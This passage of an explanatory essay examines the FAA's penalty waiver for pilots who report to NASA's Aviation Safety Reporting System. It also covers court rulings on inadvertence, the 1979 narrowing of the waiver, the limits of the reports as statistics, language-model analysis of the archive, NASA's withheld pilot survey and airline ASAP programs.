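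The circular is also legally weaker than the regulation. By its own terms it does not have the force of law, so it is unclear whether a pilot can hold the FAA to it. A federal appeals court considered a similar problem in a case about a different circular, which promised leniency for voluntary disclosure. As Kavanaugh (2009) explained in the court's opinion, the FAA had suspended a pilot named Ryan Moshea, and the NTSB had ruled that it lacked jurisdiction to hear his defense that he had complied with the circular. According to *On Occasion, the National Transportation Safety Board Administers Justice*, by the aviation lawyer Armstrong (2023), the court reversed the NTSB. The ruling helps anyone who relies on the NASA waiver, but only while the FAA leaves the waiver in place.

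### Five versions of the altitude deviation

The captain's protection depends on what happened and on how the FAA found out. In each version below, the captain reports to NASA within ten days.

| What happened | Can the FAA use the report? | Can the FAA fine or suspend the captain? |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA never learns of the climb | No | No, because it has no case |
| The FAA sees an honest mistake on radar | No | No, if the captain meets the other conditions |
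| The FAA sees the climb on radar, and the captain climbed on purpose | No | Yes |
| The FAA sees an honest mistake on radar, but found the captain in violation three years ago | No | Yes |
| The aircraft descends sharply and a flight attendant breaks an arm | Yes | Yes |

The waiver changes the result only if the FAA learns of the climb, since otherwise there is no penalty to waive. According to Air Facts Journal, the FAA usually investigates because it has information from a source other than the safety report.

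The FAA brought a case against Richard Merrell, an airline captain who mistakenly accepted a clearance that a controller had issued to another aircraft. The NTSB dismissed the FAA's allegations, but in *Garvey v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1999), the D.C. Circuit reversed the board for failing to defer to the FAA's reasonable reading of its own rules. An honest mistake can therefore be a violation, and the waiver was meant for violations of this kind.

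In the third version, the captain might have climbed to escape turbulence without waiting for permission. The FAA could not use a confession in the NASA report, but it could use the radar data, and the captain would have to show that the climb was inadvertent. In the fourth, any earlier violation of the aviation rules counts if an enforcement action established it, even if the violation did not involve altitude. Earlier counseling should not count under the circular's wording.

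Reporting might still help the captain in those two versions. The FAA considers ten factors when it chooses a penalty, including the violator's attitude, so a prompt report could lead to a shorter suspension.

In the fifth version, reporting could leave the captain worse off, because NASA would pass on the account with the captain's name and the FAA could use it as evidence.

### How the waiver became narrower

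The waiver was once much broader. Under the program that James Dow announced in 1975, one person's report within five days could protect everyone involved in the incident. Connell told AOPA that Dow wanted the incentives to be "really strong."

The FAA kept this approach when NASA took over. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), a report from the first officer would have protected the captain and the controller too, even if it named neither. The FAA had 45 days after an incident to ask NASA whether anyone had reported it. If the FAA missed the deadline, the waiver of penalties applied anyway. To answer the FAA, NASA kept the date, time, place and type of each incident, without names.

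The FAA could still punish reckless or willful conduct if it had evidence from a source other than the confidential report. The FAA's examples included buzzing people on the ground and intentionally flying a substantially overweight aircraft.

On March 16, 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond announced that he would abolish the waiver but keep reports confidential. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law review article, describes the ensuing dispute in detail. Bond told a House subcommittee that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing," he said, "and freedom from accountability is quite another." He also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close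 to a violation.

By Bond's count, the waiver had stopped about a quarter of the FAA's potential cases against airline pilots. Representative John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee, replied that about 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time. If that share applies to Bond's 116 cases, the waiver itself stopped about 84, or roughly one potential case in five.

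John Winant, who headed a business aviation association and chaired NASA's advisory subcommittee on the system, cited a much lower figure. A study of the FAA's queries to NASA in 1978 found that only 175 of about 3,300 matched a report. But Winant's figure covers every query, and many of those incidents might never have led to a case. Even after Burton's correction, Bond's figure is a better measure of how much the waiver limited FAA enforcement.

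The study also suggested that the FAA was dropping cases unnecessarily. In 21 of the 175 matches, the waiver did not apply, for instance because the act was deliberate, but FAA staff dropped the cases anyway, apparently because they had not understood the rules.

Bond had not proposed to let the FAA see the reports, but some opponents thought he had. John O'Donnell, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, warned that nobody would describe an incident in detail and then let the FAA build a case on it. Burton had foreseen this confusion and asked Bond whether ordinary pilots, who were already suspicious of the FAA, would understand the difference. If the head of the pilots' union missed it, many of its members probably would have too.

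After a hearing in April, Bond agreed to work out new terms with NASA's advisers. The terms took effect on July 1, 1979, in the FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979). The waiver now protected only people who could prove that they had reported, but it gave them ten days to report instead of five. The FAA could find them in violation, and any violation it had found since the program began in 1975 disqualified a person from the waiver. Later versions of the circular reduced that period to five years.

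At the same time, the FAA wrote its promise not to use the reports into a regulation, which it later renumbered 91.25. Pilots now had to produce their own receipts, so the FAA no longer needed to ask NASA who was covered.

Reynard, who became the system's director in 1980, said people generally agreed that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. Bond's original plan makes this plausible. But the FAA had backed down once under pressure from Congress and the aviation community, and it might have done so again.

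### Reports before and after the change

Eisenbraun expected the new terms to change who reported. Each crew member now needed a separate report, so NASA might receive more accounts of the same event. People with a violation on their record had less to gain and might stop reporting.

The published counts are too sparse to test this. NASA was receiving about 5,500 reports a year before the change and had received more than 17,000 in total by June 1979. The monthly chart in NASA's briefing begins in January 1981, so it misses the first eighteen months under the new terms. NASA received 2,568 reports in March 1996, according to the newsletter that carried its *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons*. That was more than five times the monthly average before the change. The system survived with a narrower waiver, but the number of reports could have fallen for a year or two first.

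### What counts as inadvertent

To receive the waiver, a pilot must show that the violation was both inadvertent and not deliberate. This distinction has decided several cases.

One of the first cases began on July 31, 1979, thirty days after the new terms took effect. A Western Airlines Boeing 737 bound for Sheridan, Wyoming, landed by mistake at Buffalo, Wyoming. Neither pilot had flown to Sheridan before, but each believed the other had. The captain, Lowell Ferguson, did not use the available radio aids to identify the airport. He realized where he was only after the nose wheel sank into the pavement beyond the runway.

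The FAA suspended Ferguson's certificate for 60 days. He argued that he was entitled to the waiver because he had not meant to land at the wrong airport. In *Ferguson v. National Transp. Safety Bd* (1982), the Ninth Circuit accepted that he had not knowingly landed there, but held that his conduct was reckless and therefore not inadvertent.

The court defined an inadvertent act as one that does not result from a purposeful choice. A person who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently. A person who places the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if he or she never wanted it to spill, because placing it there was a choice. Likewise, a pilot who flies too high after misreading the instruments has acted inadvertently, but a pilot who does so after choosing not to check them has not.

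The captain who misheard 10,000 feet as 11,000 would pass this test. If the captain had instead been unsure of the number and decided not to ask the controller to repeat it, the FAA could call that decision a purposeful choice, even though the aircraft would have followed the same path and the captain would have been just as surprised to learn of the error.

Most mistakes follow from some earlier choice, so the result can depend on which choice the judge examines. *NTSB Rejects ASRP Waiver Of Sanction For D.C. ADIZ Incursion*, by the aviation lawyer Reigel (2011), describes a case in which the NTSB refused to waive the sanction for a pilot who had entered restricted airspace around Washington. The version on the law firm Shackelford's site includes the objection that the FAA will naturally focus on whichever act looks most deliberate, and that this gives pilots less reason to report.

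A federal appeals court considered the problem again in *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Wiener, 2016). In September 2011, Richard Boeta flew a small jet from Texas to Florida through airspace where controllers separate aircraft by 1,000 feet instead of 2,000. An aircraft's operator needs special permission to use that airspace. An earlier operator had given up its permission for this aircraft four months before the flight. FAA inspectors met Boeta when he landed and asked for the paperwork. He filed a report with NASA within ten days, but the FAA suspended his certificate for 60 days anyway.

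The NTSB refused the waiver, saying Boeta had chosen not to check the permission before the flight. Two of the three appeals judges disagreed. They found no rule requiring a pilot to check it before every flight and pointed out that the earlier operator had a duty to tell him about the change. They also noted that the NTSB had once accepted that a pilot acted inadvertently when he ran out of fuel after failing to check his tanks. Judge Wiener warned that pilots would be less likely to report if they followed the procedure and did not receive the promised protection.

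The third judge, Stephen Higginson, thought the court should have deferred to the board. Boeta knew that the earlier operator had not dispatched this flight or any other for his employer in the previous six months. Higginson thought ignoring those signs was much like leaving the cup on the edge of the table.

I find the majority's result fairer, because Boeta and the aircraft could both fly safely in that airspace and the problem was mainly paperwork. But Higginson had a reasonable argument under the same test. The split shows how hard it is to predict whether a failure to check something will count as inadvertent, and Boeta waited almost five years after the flight for an answer.

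### The separate policy for controllers

The FAA employs air traffic controllers, so it can discipline them as well as act against a certificate. The 1976 waiver covered them along with everyone else involved in an incident. The 1979 circular excluded them and left their treatment to internal FAA directives. The current circular excludes controllers covered by the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, which resembles the joint reporting programs at airlines and has its own protections.

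Controllers' reports to NASA fell sharply after the 1970s. According to Eisenbraun, controllers sent 44.5 percent of the first 14,000 or so reports and pilots sent 47.5 percent. At 5,500 reports a year, controllers were sending roughly 200 a month. In March 1996 they sent 83, about 3 percent of the total, while pilots were reporting far more than before.

The loss of the broad waiver may explain much of this decline, but the government's dismissal of more than 11,000 striking controllers in 1981 also removed many of the people who had been reporting and probably made their replacements more cautious. The 1996 figure also covers only one month.

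Controllers began to report more again once they had their own program. NASA has received copies of those reports since November 2009. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations*, found that the program had produced far more reports than controllers had previously filed, and that NASA officials thought the reports had become more candid and detailed. Controllers may have had other reasons to use a program run with their employer's participation, so the increase can't be attributed to protection from discipline alone. But the decline and recovery suggest that confidentiality alone was not enough for many controllers.

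### Whether reporters need the waiver

Reynard's view that a reporting system needs use immunity but might manage without a waiver has some support in what people report. Connell told AOPA that about 42 percent of reports had nothing to do with infractions. People who file such reports, for example about a badly lit taxiway, have no penalty to fear and so gain nothing from the waiver.

Winant and others in the aviation community took the opposite view in 1979. They called the waiver an "absolutely critical incentive" and credited it with most of the system's early success. They also pointed to the FAA's earlier study of near midair collisions. According to testimony that Eisenbraun cites, reports to that study fell dramatically once the FAA withdrew immunity.

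That example is weaker than it first appears, because the FAA itself received the reports, with the pilots' names on them. When it withdrew immunity, pilots lost their protection from penalties and also risked handing the FAA evidence against them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) concluded from the study that people's willingness to report depended largely on whether the agency could preserve their anonymity.

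The controllers' experience is better evidence for the waiver, because NASA continued to protect their names. It suggests that some groups might report much less without a waiver, though it does not refute Reynard, since the system as a whole kept growing. People who expect the authorities to learn of their errors anyway have the most to gain from a waiver. A pilot tracked on radar, for example, can get some protection against a penalty by reporting an error to NASA within ten days.

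The waiver may also reassure people who do not understand the legal distinction. Much of the opposition to Bond came from people who thought he was about to open NASA's files to the FAA. The belief that reporting protects their licenses may persuade more pilots to report than an accurate explanation of section 91.25 would.

### Whether violators escape

Bond's complaint fairly described the 1976 waiver. A careless pilot could escape punishment because a stranger had reported the incident or because the FAA had missed a deadline, and could do so again the following month.

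The current waiver is much harder to abuse. It does not cover deliberate acts, accidents or incompetence, and anyone found to have committed a violation cannot use it for the next five years. The FAA can also revoke the certificate of someone it considers unqualified. Under the old terms, FAA inspectors had to drop a case once they learned of a report. Now they can finish the investigation and put the violation on record.

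Some people still avoid a suspension they would otherwise have served. How much this weakens deterrence depends on the kind of mistake. The threat of suspension might persuade a pilot to check a document or ask a controller to repeat a number, but it can do little to stop a tired captain from mishearing one. The courts' distinction between accidents and purposeful choices roughly matches this difference, which is a good reason to keep it despite the difficult cases.

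The waiver's current effect on enforcement is uncertain because Bond's figures predate the 1979 changes. The FAA also now settles many honest mistakes with counseling or a warning, which leaves no fine or suspension to waive.

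## What the NASA reports taught and what they cannot show

The FAA waives some penalties so that people will report to NASA. Whether the safety benefit justifies this depends on what happens after the reports arrive. The most direct evidence of that is the replies organizations send when NASA warns them of a hazard.

### How often an alert leads to a fix

The 1,464 reports NASA received in the reporting system's first three months led to 130 alert bulletins to the FAA and others. NASA had received 108 replies to the bulletins by mid-August 1976. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) lists 70 of those replies as reporting action on the problem.

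That figure overstates NASA's influence, because 19 of the 70 replies came from organizations that were already dealing with the problem when the alert arrived. The other 51 described action that was finished, under way or promised. In another 27 replies, the recipient found no problem or considered the alert wrong or too vague to investigate.

Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, gave a similar breakdown for 2006 through 2015:

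| | April to July 1976 | 2006 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent | 130 | 2,212 |
| Replies received | 108 (83%) | 939 (42%) |
| Replies reporting action begun, finished or promised after the alert | 51 (47% of replies) | About 300 (32% of replies) |
| Replies reporting action already under way | 19 (18% of replies) | About 140 (15% of replies) |
| Share of all alerts that prompted reported action | 39% | 14% |

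The decline is partly due to fewer replies. Manufacturers seem to reply less often than other recipients. According to NASA, between 24 and 36 percent of each year's alerts from 1999 through 2006 drew a reply, or 32 to 82 percent excluding manufacturers. The 14 percent figure is probably too low because some recipients may have fixed a problem without telling NASA, although some who promised to act may never have done so. Even at the lower rate, NASA's alerts prompted about 30 reported fixes a year.

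It can be hard to tell whether NASA prompted a fix. One of the first alerts concerned a misunderstanding much like that of the captain who climbed 600 feet too high. Pilots descending toward Philadelphia had to cross a point called Bucktown at 6,000 feet. A second controller then told them to maintain 5,000 feet, without meaning to cancel the restriction at Bucktown. In its reply, the FAA quoted a notice telling controllers to restate such restrictions or say that they no longer applied. It had sent that notice on March 23, 1976, three weeks before NASA's system opened. A second notice followed, so the alert may have reinforced the message, but the FAA already knew about the problem.

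In other cases the connection is clearer. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) describes a complaint that lights set into a runway were bright enough to spoil pilots' night vision just before touchdown. The airport tried several settings, asked pilots about them after landing, and made a dimmer setting the default. The larger X that Los Angeles International Airport promised to paint in 2023 was a similarly cheap fix for a problem that might never have caused an accident.

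A single report occasionally points to a wider problem. One pilot told NASA that the wings of an aircraft fitted with aftermarket winglets, upturned tips that reduce drag, had oscillated after light turbulence at about 40,000 feet. The FAA replied that it had found about 40 similar incidents and that its certification staff had begun considering a remedy. NASA chose these examples to show its successes, but the replies are fairly good evidence because they came from the organizations responsible for the fixes.

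### The sterile cockpit rule and crew training

NASA has also claimed credit for much larger changes. In its April 2026 anniversary newsletter, NASA wrote that the reporting system had "considerable" input into the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bars airline crews from nonessential tasks and conversation during taxi, takeoff and landing, and in other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. NASA also wrote that the system was "key" to the development, from about 1979, of crew resource management, which is training in how to share information, divide work and speak up when a colleague makes a mistake.

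Around 1980, Cheaney and Billings, in *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, analyzed a database of more than 22,000 NASA reports. Distraction was the condition that reporters most often described as contributing to an error, followed closely by excessive workload. The most commonly reported error was poor communication.

One example shows what a report can add to a radar record. A copilot had got up at 2:30 a.m. for a 5:00 departure. During the descent, the captain came down too slowly to meet an altitude restriction. The copilot mentioned the altitude once or twice, was distracted by turbulence and weather, and later regretted not pressing the captain harder. The aircraft crossed the restriction point several thousand feet too high, and the controller lost the required separation between it and another flight.

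Cheaney and Billings divided the account into seven events, each of which helped cause the next. The first came well before the altitude error, and radar would have recorded only the last few. The copilot also regretted not speaking up more forcefully, and crew resource management tries to solve this kind of reticence.

But this doesn't prove that the reports caused either change. Billings worked for NASA and Cheaney managed its contractor's reporting office, so their paper is not independent confirmation. Accident investigations had also given reasons for the changes. The NTSB blamed poor cockpit discipline for the 1974 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet at Charlotte, North Carolina. After a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in 1978, the board recommended that the FAA urge airlines to teach crews to manage the cockpit as a team.

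The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, said in *Aviation Safety* (2009) that the reporting system had successfully collected information about unsafe human behavior for 30 years. This outside assessment supports NASA's claim to have gathered useful evidence, but not its claim to have shaped particular rules. Most likely, accidents had already provided some evidence for those rules, and the reports added to it.

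Some of NASA's claims are even looser. It wrote that the collision-avoidance system on airliners had its "beginnings" in the reports, but it didn't explain how and got the system's name wrong. NASA did concede that nobody can know how many accidents its work has prevented.

### Why more reports may not mean more danger

The reports are much more useful for learning how something went wrong than for estimating how often it happens. The number of reports depends on how many events occur and what share of them people report, and NASA doesn't know either figure.

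Suppose pilots overshoot their assigned altitude 10,000 times in a year and report one case in ten. NASA receives 1,000 reports. The next year it receives 2,000. Any of the following could explain the increase:

| Altitude errors in the second year | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 8,000 | 25% | 2,000 |

The NASA reports alone cannot show whether flying became more dangerous or safer. At best they give a minimum number of events, because if 2,000 accurate reports describe separate events, at least 2,000 events occurred.

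The share of incidents that people report can change quickly. In 1997 NASA introduced a form designed for flight attendants. The number of incidents in its database with a report from cabin crew rose from 61 that year to 388 the next, according to Connell. That increase was too large to reflect a change in cabin safety alone. Publicity can also increase reporting. In 2006, after an airliner crashed in Kentucky while trying to take off from the wrong runway, NASA received a burst of reports about wrong runways, as its director told GAO. Pilots may have been making the same mistake for years without thinking it worth reporting.

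A fall in reports can be just as misleading. Reports dropped sharply in 2020, from 107,879 the year before, because there was less flying during the pandemic, according to Hooey. When the number passed 100,000 again in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. Much of the increase since 2020 probably came from the return of normal traffic, and the 2023 total was still slightly below the 2019 total.

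People also choose what to report. Because the waiver mainly benefits people whose mistakes the FAA might discover anyway, the archive may have too many reports of visible violations and too few of private lapses, such as a pilot briefly falling asleep and waking before anything happens.

NASA's selection of reports for full coding adds a further bias, because NASA codes every report on some subjects. By 2021, under arrangements with FAA offices, it was fully processing every report about hazardous materials or drones. A researcher who counted records in the public database could therefore overestimate how common these problems were relative to altitude errors, even among the reports NASA received.

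Counts based on coding can mislead in a similar way. Cheaney and Billings found only 17 reports in their database coded for flight crew fatigue, and only five coded for work schedules. The fatigue count amounts to fewer than one in a thousand of the crews who reported, which is implausibly low. People may not mention how they slept, may not realize that it mattered, or may describe it in words that the analyst codes as something else.

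NASA also does not verify the accounts, so anyone who relies on them should expect some errors. In the replies to alerts from 2006 through 2015, 22 percent of recipients disputed the facts and another 12 percent said they had too little information to act. Some of those who disputed the facts may have denied a real problem to protect themselves.

De-identification makes these errors harder to find and can hide patterns. If ten pilots at one airline report that exhausting schedules led to mistakes, the airline could have a scheduling problem. Ten such reports from ten airlines might instead point to a weakness in the national rules. Once NASA has removed the companies' names, outside researchers can't tell which it is.

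Charles Billings, who helped design the system, thought its value lay in careful reading of the accounts, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events," and he did not expect it to measure risk. From reports like the captain's, readers can learn how a crowded radio message leads a pilot to set the wrong altitude, but not whether such errors became more common last year.

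### Using language models to read the archive

NASA's analysts do not have time to read the reports carefully. Researchers have long used software to sort aviation reports by topic and have recently begun using large language models to extract more detail.

Matthews (2025), in *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, looked for things that people did right. Matthews, a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model small enough to run on a laptop. Given a role, a task, some context and an answer format, the model searched the reports for four kinds of behavior: anticipating trouble, monitoring the situation, responding to problems and learning from them. The reports included 10,664 of aircraft overshooting an altitude and 16,529 of encounters with turbulence.

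Communication mattered in all four kinds of behavior and across types of event. Airline crews more often described following procedures and checklists, while noncommercial pilots relied more on solving problems themselves. This is plausible because airlines give their crews more procedures to follow. But Matthews did not report checking the model's answers against human readers' answers. Many of the lessons the model extracted, such as "Stay Vigilant and Focused", are also too general to help anyone redesign a procedure.

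*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses language models to turn NASA's reports into descriptions of possible hazards. Traceability matters because a safety engineer needs to check whether a scenario came from a pilot's account or was generated without a source.

*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) tests a small language model on accounts of aviation events, first with instructions alone and then with relevant reference material added. It starts from the objection that categorizing a report does not show how one event led to another. "Altitude deviation" would correctly label the captain's report, but the useful lesson is that a crowded transmission led to a misheard number, which led to the wrong setting. Cheaney and Billings had analysts reconstruct such chains by hand more than forty years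 earlier.

NASA seems to expect more analysis of this kind. In a May 2026 notice on *ASRS Database Online*, it asked people who run automated scripts on the data how they used the downloads, because it was changing the database's structure.

A model would probably be most useful before NASA destroys the original reports. It could extract the captain's explanation from a report that no analyst has time to code, although NASA would first have to satisfy people who worry that automated processing could expose them. Even if the model processed every report perfectly, self-selection would remain a problem because some people never file reports.

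### The pilot survey that NASA withheld

NASA had already tried a method that could, in principle, measure how often things went wrong. In 1997 a White House commission called for cutting the rate of fatal aviation accidents by four-fifths within ten years, and NASA began planning the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, a survey that would track the smaller events that come before accidents. Interviewers would telephone a random sample of pilots and ask how much they had flown and how often particular events had happened to them.

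Researchers who know both the number of events and the number of flights can calculate a rate. If 1,000 pilots describe 60 bird strikes in 60,000 flights, the rate is one per 1,000 flights. Because the researchers choose whom to call, a new form or a well-publicized crash also has much less influence over who takes part.

The team prepared the survey with unusual care. It studied how pilots organize their memories of flights so that it could order the questions to help them remember. In a trial with about 600 airline pilots, it compared written questionnaires, telephone calls and in-person interviews, and tested six recall periods. It chose telephone calls and eventually settled on asking about the previous 60 days for most of the survey.

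Interviews ran from spring 2001 to December 2004. According to *Statement of Michael D. Griffin* (2007), the project reached about 24,000 airline pilots and about 5,000 pilots in general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military. GAO put the number of airline interviews at more than 25,000. The project cost $11.3 million. About 80 percent of the pilots approached agreed to take part, according to a congressman quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists.

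NASA had planned to survey controllers, flight attendants and mechanics too, and then find another organization to run the survey permanently, but it did neither. The FAA was an obvious candidate, but it thought some questions were irrelevant or duplicated other data, and it never agreed with NASA on the project's merits. In January 2007 NASA handed an online version to the Air Line Pilots Association, which never fully put it into use.

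By then the Associated Press had asked for the results. NASA refused in a letter that mentioned the airlines' "commercial welfare", which led to a congressional hearing on October 31, 2007. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, told the committee that he disagreed with the way the letter was written and promised to release what he could. He said the legal ground for refusing was that the data probably contained confidential commercial information.

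Griffin also had to answer reports that NASA was destroying the data. He said that, as part of closing its contract with Battelle, NASA had told the company to recover or securely destroy copies held outside its main California office. He added that Battelle and NASA still had master copies, and that NASA had since told everyone to keep their records. If his account was accurate, the data were never at risk, but the order looked bad while NASA was refusing to publish the data.

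NASA released more than 16,000 pages on New Year's Eve, just as a teleconference with reporters began. Griffin said the agency had not fully analyzed the data and did not intend to. According to SpaceNews, he doubted the survey because it suggested engines failed four times as often as other records showed.

This was a reasonable warning about engine failures, which other systems record fairly well. For example, two pilots on the same flight might both have described the same failure, which would inflate an estimate that did not correct for double counting. But it was a weak reason to dismiss the whole survey, which was most valuable for events that nobody else counted. A mistake about engine failures does not show how accurate the answers about those other events were.

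The release made the question harder to settle because NASA withheld details to protect pilots and companies. It gave only the year of each interview and left the number of flights out of the main file, so researchers could not properly calculate the rate of events such as bird strikes. A second release in September 2008 included the number of flights in broad ranges, but split each pilot's answers into separate files that nobody could link. Researchers could no longer check whether a pilot who reported an implausible number of bird strikes had also given implausible answers to other questions.

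Two reviews in 2009 reached different judgments. GAO concluded that NASA had planned and designed the survey according to accepted principles and had shown that the idea could work. It also found weaknesses in the sampling and record-keeping, and said anyone restarting the survey would need to revise it.

*An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), by the National Research Council, was harsher and advised against using the public data to calculate rates or trends. The council, which advises the government on science, found that the sample included too many pilots of large wide-body aircraft and too few pilots of small ones. It also found that many answers were implausibly large and that some questions required information pilots would not have had.

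The reviews conflict less than they seem to, because GAO mainly judged whether a survey of this kind could succeed, while the council judged whether the published numbers were reliable. The reviews support trying again with a better survey, but not treating the old results as hidden proof that flying was dangerous.

The council's experience is the strongest evidence that NASA was too secretive. Congress had called for an assessment of the survey, and NASA asked the council for an independent one, but the council's committee saw only the edited data. The committee could not determine how much detail NASA could safely have released, but it found that NASA could have published flight totals for more groups of pilots without endangering their confidentiality. GAO noted that other agencies had ways to give approved researchers access to sensitive data.

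NASA had good reason to protect the pilots, who had answered after being promised confidentiality. But the project had kept no link between their names and their answers, and its managers had not planned for releasing the data. NASA could not punish the pilots and had no airline to protect, yet it still withheld information that outsiders needed to judge its work. Its independence from the FAA made it safer for pilots to report their own mistakes to NASA, but did not guarantee that NASA would share what it learned.

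## Airline employee reports reviewed jointly with the FAA

In 1994 Captain Scott Griffith started a program at American Airlines that asked pilots to report their mistakes to the company, with an FAA inspector helping to decide what to do about each report. Unlike NASA, which keeps reports away from the enforcer, American invited the enforcer to read them under agreed limits. The FAA issued its first guidance on such programs in January 1997 and calls them Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs). They spread slowly at first. According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, the only one was still a test for pilots at a single airline when Sandia Laboratories studied how the programs reached decisions, for a report published in May 2000.

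In 1975 the pilots' union wanted someone other than the FAA to receive reports. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), the union usually reviews reports with the FAA and helps decide what happens to them.

### The agreement and the committee

An ASAP starts with a memorandum of understanding between the airline, the FAA and usually a union. The FAA's current circular, *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), includes a template, and the agency does not accept agreements that depart from the circular's terms. Any party can withdraw at any time for any reason, but reports already in progress keep the program's protections.

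Each party appoints one member to an event review committee. Suppose the captain who climbed 600 feet too high reports to the airline's ASAP. The program's manager, usually an airline employee, records the report and sends it to the committee, with or without the captain's name. The committee may interview the captain. The FAA expects its member to find out whether the agency has independent evidence of the event, such as a controller's report.

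The committee decides by consensus whether to accept the report into the program and what corrective action to recommend. Members do not all have to prefer the same decision, but each must be able to accept it. The airline's managers and the union's leaders are not supposed to overrule their representatives.

If the committee cannot agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, or a pilot's medical fitness or qualifications, the FAA member decides whether to accept it. These are the cases that matter most to the captain, who must therefore trust the FAA to tell an honest mistake from a reckless one, as pilots had to in 1975. Unlike in 1975, the inspector must first argue the point with the airline and the union.

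The FAA (2018) made the inspector's attendance at meetings optional in some circumstances, and the current circular requires it only for reports of possible violations, crimes, reckless conduct, and medical or qualification problems. An inspector could, for example, skip a discussion of a badly lit taxiway and read the minutes later.

### Which reports qualify

The committee must exclude reports of events outside the employee's job. It must also exclude reports of reckless or intentional violations, with a narrow exception for emergencies, and reports involving what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. It may exclude a report of a mistake that the same person has repeated after the committee tried to correct the cause.

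Under the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, a report now counts as valid unless the committee, or the FAA member when the committee is divided, finds that it fails the criteria. An airline can circulate a report internally before the committee meets, as long as it adds a warning that the report has not been reviewed. If the committee then rejects the report, the reporter loses protection from FAA enforcement.

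How the FAA can use a rejected report depends on why the committee rejected it. If the report involves one of the Big Five, the FAA can use all of it as evidence, including anything the captain told the committee in an interview, and the airline can use it for discipline. If the reason is something else, such as recklessness, the FAA member passes on only the flight number, time, place and apparent violation. The FAA can then open a case, but must find its evidence elsewhere.

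Rejected ASAP reports have weaker protection than reports to NASA. Section 91.25 bars the FAA from using NASA reports or information derived from them, but a rejected ASAP report can lead the FAA to investigate the employee who filed it.

A report can also implicate a colleague. If a captain's report suggests that the first officer broke a rule too, the committee may invite the first officer to file a separate report. If the first officer does not file in time, the committee refers the possible violation to the FAA.

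### Events known only from the report

The FAA calls a report "sole-source" when all the available evidence of an event comes from ASAP reports. If a controller also reported the captain's climb, the ASAP report would not be sole-source.

This distinction once determined whether the captain received a warning. The FAA closed accepted sole-source reports without action but sent a warning notice or letter of correction when it had other evidence, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's 2009 audit, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program*. The FAA stopped taking these administrative actions on accepted reports in October 2015. It now takes no action against the captain in either case, provided the committee accepts the report and the captain completes any corrective action.

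Pilots once had to report within 24 hours of the event. Sole-source reports now have no deadline, and the committee can accept other late reports if it thinks that would best serve safety.

An accepted ASAP report gives better protection than the waiver for people who report to NASA, which still allows a formal finding of violation. ASAP also bars the airline from using the report's contents to discipline the captain, unless the report involves one of the Big Five, but the airline may act on information it obtained independently.

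### What the committee can require

The committee can ask the captain to accept counseling, retraining or a new examination. The airline should keep this out of the captain's training and personnel records. If the captain refuses or does not complete what the committee asked for, the committee excludes the report and refers the event to the FAA.

The committee has less power over the airline. If it concludes that the captain misheard the altitude because the airline's schedule had left the crew exhausted, it can recommend a different schedule. The airline may adopt, change or decline the recommendation, and if it declines, the program's manager records the reason. The FAA keeps its ordinary powers over the airline and can handle a violation by the airline through a separate program for airlines that disclose their own violations.

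In FAA surveys of pilots' committees, four of ten respondents in fiscal 2005, four of twelve in 2006 and none of four in 2007 said their committee had made recommendations that the company had not implemented. These numbers are very small, and some of the recommendations may have been impractical or still under consideration.

### One altitude deviation, two systems

The captain's report would have different consequences in the two systems:

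| | Report to NASA | Report to an ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who can learn the captain's name? | NASA staff, until they return the identification strip | The program's manager, and the committee if it receives the full report or interviews the captain |
| Who can require retraining? | Nobody at NASA | The committee, including its FAA member |
| How soon could a fix come? | Analysts read the report within five working days, but another organization must make any fix | The airline can act as soon as the committee makes a recommendation |
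| Who else in the industry hears of it? | Potentially everyone, through alerts, the newsletter and the public database | Possibly nobody outside the airline and the FAA, unless the airline shares the report |
| What if a flight attendant broke an arm? | NASA sends the report to the NTSB with the captain's name | The committee can accept and protect the report |

ASAP's speed advantage depends on how soon the committee meets. In 2006, one committee considered the pilots' report seven days after an accident. At some airlines, FAA inspectors did not receive reports until weeks after the event.

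The captain can use both systems, because many airlines forward ASAP reports to NASA. The FAA told the inspector general's auditors in 2009 that at least 60 percent of NASA's reports from airline employees were ASAP reports. If the committee rejected the captain's ASAP report as a repeat of an earlier mistake, the captain might still qualify for the NASA waiver.

### The growth of the programs

In January 2009, 73 airlines had a total of 172 agreements. Sixty-six covered pilots, 44 dispatchers, 43 mechanics, 14 flight attendants and five other groups. By March 2025, the FAA listed 262 operators with 767 programs, or about three per operator.

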